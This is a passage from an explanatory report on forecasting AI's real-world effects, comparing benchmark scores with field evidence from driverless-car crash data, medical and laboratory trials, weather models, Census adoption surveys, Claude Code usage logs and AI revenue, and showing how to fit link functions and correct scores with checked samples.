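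These surprises matter because serious crashes are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If people cause r deaths per mile, the answer is about

miles needed = 3 ÷ r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A car could handle all ordinary traffic for years without driving enough to show this.

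Many forecasters in the 2010s expected the last part to go quickly. In 2016, Ford planned to have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride-hailing by 2021, and Lyft's president expected most of the company's rides to be autonomous within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these three forecasts came true on time. The forecasters treated cars that could drive impressively under supervision as nearly ready to drive alone, but most of the remaining work was in handling situations that had not come up in the demonstrations. Brooks published more cautious dated predictions in 2018.

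Driverless cars have since made a lot of progress. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In Phoenix, its total rose from 68.6 million to 92.1 million in the first half of that year. A forecaster who concluded from the missed deadlines that driverless cars would never work would have been badly wrong. Still, 271 million miles is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.

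### Reading the crash data

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. It reports 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury and 95% fewer that cause a serious injury or death. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. Waymo collects and publishes these data itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, also finds a large advantage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

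People don't report all their crashes, so Waymo's comparison raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the human figures and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Neither the correction nor these choices could plausibly account for the whole difference.

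The size of the advantage varies a good deal by city and type of crash. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives the institute's figures for each city.

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
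| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin figure from IIHS rests on a small sample, and San Francisco is more instructive. Waymo's cars have nearly the same rate of injury crashes there as in Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A forecaster who applied the 90% to a city with safer human drivers would expect too large an improvement.

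Raw crash counts mislead in the other direction because they tend to rise as a company adds cars. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road. More than 80% of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury. Counts of human interventions are even harder to interpret. California has required companies to report when a safety driver takes over during testing, but the number depends on how cautious the driver is and how difficult the roads are. It also doesn't measure how a car performs with no driver in it.

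The evidence on deaths is still the weakest. Waymo has only just reached the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and their figure assumes no deaths. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, though the cars did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The data also cover only the conditions in which companies choose to operate. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Tesla stops its robotaxis in Austin at 11 p.m., and Musk says the main obstacle to later hours is avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark.

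Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash that was hard to anticipate. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Four vehicles drove around it safely, but the driver of a fifth hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Stopping is usually the safe response when a self-driving car has a problem, but here it helped cause the crash. Such cases are unusual, though. In 48 of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

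### Radiologists after 2016

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

The ten years in Hinton's forecast are nearly over, and radiologists are in demand. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

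His explanation of the mistake is largely right. A forecast about reading images became advice about a whole profession, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans a patient needs. Hospitals also have to work out who is liable when software misses a tumour. The staffing figures don't rule out an effect from AI, because demand for scans has grown and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI.

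The Swedish MASAI trial shows that AI can improve breast screening when a health service builds it into the process. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, without a significant rise in false alarms.

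Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which a better screening programme should reduce. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the lighter workload did much harm. The MASAI result is much better evidence for a forecast about breast screening than any score on old scans, because it reflects what radiologists did with the software's advice.

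### Good answers that patients could not use

Language models do very well on written medical cases. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this skill helps people without medical training. The study gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. It randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home.

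When the researchers gave the cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time, and the participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. People with a language model did no better on either question than those without one.

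The models had the knowledge, but people often left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from those a model offered. Bean and colleagues also tested patients simulated by another language model. These did better than the real participants, so testing with them instead would have hidden the problem. The models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone who is really ill can describe symptoms that such a case leaves out.

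Language models have done better as a check on professionals. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. A tool built on an OpenAI model read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

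In the Penda study, patients did not have to know what to ask, and a trained person decided what to do with the advice. That probably explains much of the difference from the British trial, though the two studies also used different models and measured different things. OpenAI helped to run the Penda study. Patients in its two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards, so it is weak evidence of better health, though it is good evidence of better decisions.

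### Novices in a laboratory

Strong scores on biology benchmarks have raised the concern that AI could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks without human guidance. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of the time.

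Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This result does not rule out an effect from AI. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers later pooled the results from all the tasks, using modelling they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

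In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish. Both figures were much too high, so they clearly misjudged how hard the work was for beginners. It's unclear whether they also misjudged how much AI would help, because their figures imply that it would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial can't rule out.

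Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices because experts write the questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The British medical trial supports this explanation. However, the participants in Hong and colleagues' study used models from mid-2025, had four hours of training with them and could not practise outside the sessions. Newer models and more skilled users could do better, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. For people responsible for security, it is a rough estimate for one group at one time and does not justify dismissing later benchmark gains.

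### Why weather forecasting moved faster

AI weather forecasting went from research papers to routine use in about two years. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast appeared in leading journals in 2023. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model daily alongside its physics-based one.

Testing a weather model is almost the same as using it. Researchers give the model a description of the atmosphere on a given day, then compare its prediction for the following days with the recorded weather. Meteorologists give it the same kind of input and want the same output. Unlike some models used in physical or clinical work, it doesn't have to grip objects or rely on patients to describe their symptoms. Weather services could also add it to the forecasts they already distributed, without building a new service.

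This suggests that test results carry over best when the test measures real outcomes under the conditions of use. A robot simulator only calculates what would happen, and a written medical case has no real patient to examine. Waymo's driverless miles meet this standard for the streets where its cars already operate, but not for a snowy city where they have never driven.

Even in weather forecasting, an AI model's good average accuracy may not carry over to the days when a forecast matters most. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European centre's physics-based model. Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly gave better forecasts of temperature and wind. The researchers then looked only at places and times where heat, cold or wind broke the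 records set between 1979 and 2017, the AI models' training period. The physics-based model was better at almost every forecast length on these roughly 249,000 records, though a single heatwave can account for many of them.

The AI models underestimated the extremes, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which temperatures broke the record. They behaved as if temperatures could not go far beyond those in their training data. The physics-based model calculates from equations that still apply in unprecedented heat, and its errors grew much less.

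Choosing events because they turned out to be extreme can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where a model had forecast a record, and the physics-based model still performed better. They tested only two years, 2018 and 2020. The AI models they used are no longer new, so the size of the gap may have changed.

An average score can easily hide such a weakness. Suppose (with invented numbers) that records make up 1% of cases, and that an AI model's errors are 10% smaller than the physics model's on ordinary days but 30% larger on record-breaking ones. Its average error relative to the physics model is

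0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 1.30 = 0.904

The AI model looks almost 10% better overall, but it is much worse in the heatwaves and storms that kill people. A weather service deciding whether to base its heat warnings on an AI model should check how the model did on past record-breaking days, even if its average is good.

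## Choosing deployment data and reading it correctly

Controlled trials like those in Swedish breast screening and the Nairobi clinics are rare, so most forecasters have to rely on evidence from people's use of AI at work, such as surveys, software logs, bills, business records and incident reports. Each kind of evidence covers a different step between compute and impact.

| Kind of data | What it measures | Who collects it | Usual age when published | Step it informs |
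|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption surveys | Firms or people who say they use AI | Statistical agencies, central banks, academics, consultancies | Under three weeks to ten months | Adoption |
| Usage logs | What people ask a system to do and how long it runs | AI developers, software vendors | Weeks to months | Accepted work, depth of adoption |
| Revenue and payments | What customers pay | AI companies, payment firms | About two weeks for card data, months for company accounts | Adoption |
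| Operational records | Code merged, scans read, miles driven | The organisation doing the work | Months, if it publishes them at all | Accepted work, output, and impact if there is a comparison group |
| Incident reports | Failures that someone noticed and reported | Companies, regulators, insurers, journalists | Days to months | Harm, which counts against impact |

Operational records come closest to measuring output, but outsiders rarely see them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a vendor of software for engineering managers, combines usage logs from Anthropic's Claude Code with operational records of developers' output from GitHub. The logs alone show how long an agent ran, and adding the GitHub data can show whether longer runs go together with more finished code, though not whether they caused it.

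Incident reports are good for finding failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the Waymo that stopped on a freeway. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because the count rises with use and includes only mistakes that someone noticed. For example, if an AI tool drops a clause from a contract, the mistake goes unreported unless someone spots it.

### The Census Bureau's changing question

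Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses. Results come out less than three weeks after the period they describe, which is very quick for official statistics. (By contrast, USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) uses Census data on households that were ten months old when the bureau released them.)

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces how the bureau has changed the wording of its question about AI use. Until autumn 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose office staff wrote emails with a chatbot could truthfully say no. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", so the furniture maker would say yes. Below, the figures for the old question come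 from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the later figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Question | Period | Firms saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| AI in any business function | 3–16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | 13–26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
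| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 5–18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | 19 October–1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

Almost all of the jump from 10% to 17.3% came from the new wording. Under the old wording, reported use had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). Two more months at that rate would have added less than one point. The effect of the wording can't be separated more exactly from growth in use because a government shutdown interrupted the survey just before the change (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*).

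Joining the old and new series would make adoption appear to grow by about 14 points a year, but on the broader question alone it grew by about 8. The bureau also draws a new sample of firms every year, which could create another break, but the figures before and after the July 2026 changeover were nearly the same, at 21.5% and 21.8%.

The latest rewording followed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first survey with the new term, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The lower "yes" share is therefore no evidence that firms are giving up on AI, but the figures aren't firm evidence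 of growth either, because the firms that the new term confused may differ from the rest and the bureau hasn't explained the change.

People have misread small movements in this survey before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. On the broader question, Willison finds that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

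The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that these expectations were too high in 2023, when firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter but it grew by 14%. The expectations have since become more accurate. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Firms' own plans are a sensible starting point for forecasting this series six months ahead.

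### Counting firms, workers or customers

Surveys of AI use can produce very different figures even in the same month. Allen compares three from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which individuals answer, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which executives answer, 78% of workers were at firms that used AI.

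These figures conflict less than they seem to. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports two adoption rates from the same survey, 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure still isn't the share of workers who use AI, because it counts all 10,000 employees of a company even if only the marketing team uses it. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools.

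Other samples over-represent early adopters. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, measures the share of its business customers that pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts this share at 55.9% for September 2026, more than twice the Census figure. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) presents it as more than half of "all businesses", although Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US firms. Ramp's data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers the measured share.

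The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of small businesses whose owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Owners who seek out business training may well be keener on new tools than most, so the 86% is weak evidence of adoption at the typical small firm. Only 15% of the surveyed firms had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

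That second number points to the main weakness of adoption rates, which count a firm that tried a chatbot last week the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A forecaster who treated 69% adoption as 69% of the eventual effect would greatly overestimate the effect so far.

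### How long Claude Code works alone

Usage logs can show this depth of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions in Claude Code. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. A headline saying that agents now work alone for twice as long would describe the longest 0.1% of turns and mislead readers about the typical one.

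Anthropic warns that those 45 minutes are not directly comparable with METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's figure is the time the agent ran, while METR's is the time a skilled person would need for the task. If the model took 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, the log would contain a 20-minute turn. METR's tests also involve no user who might interrupt and no real consequences if something goes wrong. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that people use about 15% of what the model can do.

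A faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn. Anthropic sells a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If producing output took up all of a 45-minute turn, the faster version would finish it in 18 minutes.

New users can shift the figures too. Suppose (with invented numbers) that experienced users produce 100 turns of over 45 minutes in every 100,000. If newcomers add another 100,000 short turns, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long. The length exceeded by one turn in a thousand then falls below 45 minutes, even though nobody has changed how they work. This may partly explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests this growth as one reason.

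Anthropic was measuring its own product, and privacy rules prevented even its researchers from reading the conversations. Claude did much of the classification, including judging whether tasks had succeeded, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The study reports the unimpressive median alongside the growth in long turns, which makes it more credible than a typical vendor's success story, but it covers one company's customers and mostly software work.

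Logs also cover the models people used at the time, which are rarely the best available. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* reports that Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model, made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses on Ramp bought a month after its launch. Average results from that month would have been very weak evidence of what Fable 5 could do.

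### Does low use mean unused capability?

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests show that the models can complete long tasks without help.
2. In real use, they work alone for much shorter periods.
3. The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, so something other than capability was holding them back.
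4. When Anthropic's own staff gave Claude Code more independence, their results improved. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The obvious rival explanation is that users withhold autonomy because the models are not reliable enough. Suppose someone hands over a task that would take five hours by hand, and checking the result takes one hour. A success saves the five hours. After a failure, the user has to do the task anyway and also spends four hours undoing the damage (all these numbers are invented). With a 50% success rate, the average saving is

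0.5 × 5 − 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5 hours

At 50% reliability, handing over the task loses half an hour on average, so a sensible user would keep it. At 80%, handing it over saves 2.2 hours. A model can therefore have a five-hour time horizon at 50% reliability and still offer no useful autonomy on five-hour tasks, in which case supervising it closely would not be wasteful.

The steady growth in long turns could reflect users slowly learning to trust the tool, gradual improvements to the product, or a new model to which users take weeks to hand longer tasks. The results from Anthropic's staff are ambiguous too. The models improved during those months, so staff may have stepped in less often because Claude Code needed less help.

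The best evidence for an overhang is that people give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Both groups were using the tool in the same few months, so better models can't easily explain the whole difference. Part of it may arise because people who had bad results probably gave up before their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't stopped watching.

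Many turns end for reasons that have little to do with trust. Of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to request a missing password or other access, which a more capable model would still need.

Ramp's economists also looked for unsupervised agents by measuring Sunday's share of weekly AI token use, as Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes. Agents that work without people should keep working at weekends, so wider use of them should raise this share. It fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Perfectly even use across the week would give 14.3%.

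This is decent evidence that employees still start and supervise most business use. It doesn't show that autonomous work has declined, because total use was growing and 6.3% of a much larger total may be more Sunday work than before. It also doesn't show what agents could do if companies let them run all weekend.

Models probably have unused capability (an overhang) on some tasks and are too unreliable on others. The difference matters for forecasts because autonomy could rise quickly without a new model if only users' habits limit it, but not if the model makes too many errors. A developer could test which limit applies by randomly giving some users more permissive settings with the same model. If those users accept as much of the work as other users do and undo no more of it, the model had unused capability. Anthropic's study includes no such experiment.

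### Revenue and what it leaves out

Revenue is harder to inflate with casual use than a survey answer, because customers have to pay. But AI companies often quote an annualised run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rather than booked revenue, which is what a company earned over a whole period.

For a fast-growing company, run rate can be much higher than booked revenue. If monthly revenue starts at $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, it reaches $2.85 billion in December. The run rate is then $34.2 billion, while booked revenue for the year is $21.4 billion. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion for the whole year. Its run rate late in the year could be far above $35 billion without either figure being wrong. Comparing one year's booked revenue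 with the next year's run rate would therefore overstate the company's growth.

A run rate also assumes that the latest month will repeat. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion out of $16.3 billion, came from metered use, according to its stock-market filing. Metered customers can immediately cut their spending by using less or switching to a cheaper model.

When token prices fall, spending on AI can grow more slowly than its use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the average price of a million tokens at $1.15 in March 2026 and $0.68 by the end of the summer. A firm that spent the same amount at both prices would get about 1.7 times as many tokens at the lower price. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October, but this doesn't show that their use had stalled. Token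 counts don't measure work either, because a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens for the same task.

Early payment data can also be revised. Ramp first put July spending among its heaviest-spending 1% of firms at about $7,400 per employee, then raised this to about $8,000 after more transactions came in. August's figure of $7,205 is less than 3% below the first July estimate but almost 10% below the revised one.

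Spending doesn't measure benefit, even when the spending figures are final. A company may pay for subscriptions that nobody uses, and people may gain a great deal from tools that cost them nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that US consumers got $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid, mostly from free or nearly free tools. That estimate is much less certain than a sales figure, but leaving the benefit out would value it at zero.

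### Matching the data to the forecast

Forecasters should start with the quantity they want to forecast and then look for data on it, because those who start with whichever number is rising fastest usually end up forecasting something else.

| Forecast target | Where to start | What not to use in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US firms using AI | Census survey, within one question wording | Share of Ramp's customers paying for AI |
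| Share of workers using AI daily | Surveys of individual workers | Share of firms using AI |
| How long agents work alone | Developers' logs, including the median | METR time horizons |
| An AI company's sales next year | Booked revenue, with prices and volumes | Run rate alone |
| Useful output per worker | Operational records with a comparison group | Tokens or spending |
| Frequency of serious failures | Incident reports divided by amount of use | Number of incidents |

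The following steps should catch most of the errors described above.

1. Write down the outcome, the population and the date, precisely enough that someone else could check the forecast.
2. Find data on that outcome. If there are none, use the nearest earlier step in the chain and estimate the missing step separately.
3. Compare the people and tasks in the data with those in the forecast, and find out which models they were using.
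4. Look for changes in wording, sample or price. Costa argues that a new version of a measure needs an explicit link to the old one, which requires measuring some of the same things both ways. Without that, start the trend again at the break.
5. Add a second indicator from a different collector, preferably one with different faults. Two surveys of enthusiastic early adopters will agree with each other and may both be wrong.

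A forecast might target the share of US workers who use generative AI at work every day in November 2027. In the Real-Time Population Survey, that share was 12% in November 2025, up 2.9 points in a year. Adding 2.9 points a year gives about 18%, and repeating the 32% growth rate gives about 21%. Allen cites a Gallup survey from mid-2025 that found 8% of workers using AI daily, when the Real-Time Population Survey figure was probably about 11%. If that ratio held, 18% in the Real-Time Population Survey would correspond to about 13% in Gallup's. The choice of survey therefore makes a bigger difference than the choice of growth curve, so the forecast needs to name the survey that will be used to resolve it.

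## Estimating the correction from test scores and field results

A forecaster of AI use at work can extend an existing survey series, but many other targets have no such series. A software firm may want to know how much of the next model's code its reviewers will accept, when all it will have on release day is a test score. It then needs a link function, an estimated relation that converts a digital score into an expected field result. The work goes in this order:

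1. State the target outcome, such as the share of AI-written changes that the firm's reviewers will merge in June 2027.
2. Find systems with both a digital score and a field result on that outcome.
3. Fit a link function to those pairs.
4. Use it to predict newer systems that played no part in the fit, and record how far off it is.
5. Carry the uncertainty into the forecast, including uncertainty about the shape of the link.

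Finding pairs of test scores and field results is usually the hardest part. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and even a time horizon is a test result rather than a field result. Most forecasters will have to collect some field results themselves.

### A simple link function

The simplest useful model is a straight line with an allowance for time:

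field result = a + b × score + c × time + error

Suppose the score and the field result are both percentages, and time is in years since the first system in the data.

- a is the field result that the line gives for a score of zero at the start date. It sets the level and rarely means anything by itself.
- b is the number of points by which the field result rises for each extra point of score.
- c is the yearly change in the field result at a fixed score. It could be positive because users get better at working with AI, or negative because leaked test answers make the same score worth less each year.
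- The error is whatever the line misses for a particular system. Its typical size helps to determine how wide the forecast interval should be.

Forecasters who use the raw score are also assuming a link function, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and they usually don't check that assumption.

Scores tend to rise over time, which makes b and c hard to separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores have risen by exactly 20 points a year and field results by 12. Each row of the table fits that history perfectly, but the rows give different forecasts if the benchmark saturates and next year's score rises by only 5 points.

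| b | c | Field gain when the score rises 20 points in a year | Field gain when it rises 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 1.0 | −8 | 12 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

A forecaster can estimate b by comparing systems released in the same month with different scores, and c by comparing systems with the same score released in different years, but more data from the same trend would not help. Weak and cheap models are therefore worth including, even in a forecast about the best ones.

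Noise in the scores also makes the fitted slope too flat. If a fifth of the variation among measured scores is noise, a true slope of 0.8 will come out at about 0.64. In an example from Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the true effect of a product change on a test explains 60% of the variation in its effect on users, but with realistic noise in both measurements it appears to explain only 24%. A weak correlation between scores and field results may therefore just mean that the samples were small. The remedy is to subtract the noise, whose size is usually known from the number of tasks and users, before fitting the link.

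### A link from training compute to working time

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) used an experiment to estimate how the time people take on professional tasks changes with model progress and training compute. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did paid tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year of model progress, and about 6% less for each tenfold increase in training compute.

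The compute estimate is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.31 implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Merali multiplies the estimate by the yearly growth in compute, gets somewhat more than half of the 8%, and attributes the rest to better algorithms. This split is doubtful because a line fitted to compute alone also picks up some of the effect of better algorithms.

Expert graders marked the quality of the work out of 7. On analytical tasks, the models' own answers gained about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People using the models averaged about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. People using the strongest models submitted worse work than those models produced alone. For the same models and tasks, b is clearly positive if the outcome is the model's answer and about zero if it is the work that people submit.

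This may not hold in ordinary jobs. Most participants came from an online research platform, and they used a chat window without the tools that current agents have. Merali (2024), an earlier paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reports an experiment with 300 translators in which a tenfold increase in compute made the work 12.3% faster and did raise its quality, by 0.18 standard deviations. A link fitted to one occupation can be badly wrong for another.

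### Correcting a score with a checked sample

Once the new model is available, a forecaster can measure its gap directly. An automatic grader marks a large number of tasks, and people check a small sample of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two:

estimated field result = mean automatic score on many tasks + mean of (human score − automatic score) on the checked tasks

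The mean automatic score is precise but may be biased, and the checked tasks provide an estimate of the bias. Suppose automatic tests pass 70% of a model's solutions to 500 tasks (an invented rate), and maintainers check 95 of the tasks. METR's unadjusted gap between test passes and maintainers' approval, 34.9 points, can stand in for the correction:

70% − 34.9 points = 35.1%

METR's gap is an average over five models, so this only illustrates the method. The 95% interval is

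estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ tasks checked + variance of the automatic scores ÷ tasks graded)

If maintainers never accept a solution that fails the tests, the two variances are about 0.23 and 0.21, and the result is 35%, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 95 checked tasks. Grading 5,000 tasks automatically instead of 500 would narrow the interval by less than a percentage point on each side.

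In this example, the automatic grades are almost useless, because the 95 human judgements alone would also have given 35%, plus or minus 10 points. When the grader's only mistake is passing bad work, its grades narrow the interval only if people accept more than half of the solutions it passes. If maintainers accepted 60 of every 70 passing solutions, the interval would be about plus or minus 7 points, compared with 10 from the human judgements alone. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to give the automatic scores less weight when they are poor predictors, so that they rarely make the estimate worse.

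The method can save a lot of checking when the predictions are good. In a test on astronomical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Without the automatic predictions, they needed 449.

The correction is valid only if the checked tasks are a random sample of all the tasks. Suppose half of the 500 tasks are small repairs with a gap of 20 points, and half are larger changes with a gap of 50. The right correction is 35 points. If reviewers check only small repairs because those are quicker to check, the correction will be 20 points and the estimate will be 50% instead of 35%. Checking more small repairs would narrow the interval but leave the estimate 15 points too high.

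If reviewers check some tasks of each kind, the forecaster can reweight the two groups to match their shares of the 500. This doesn't work if nobody checked any larger changes, or if reviewers chose tasks for an unrecorded reason. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the data can rarely show whether the checked tasks are representative. Choosing the tasks at random from the start is safer. Song and colleagues also warn against training a grader on the tasks later used to measure its errors, because the errors will look too small.

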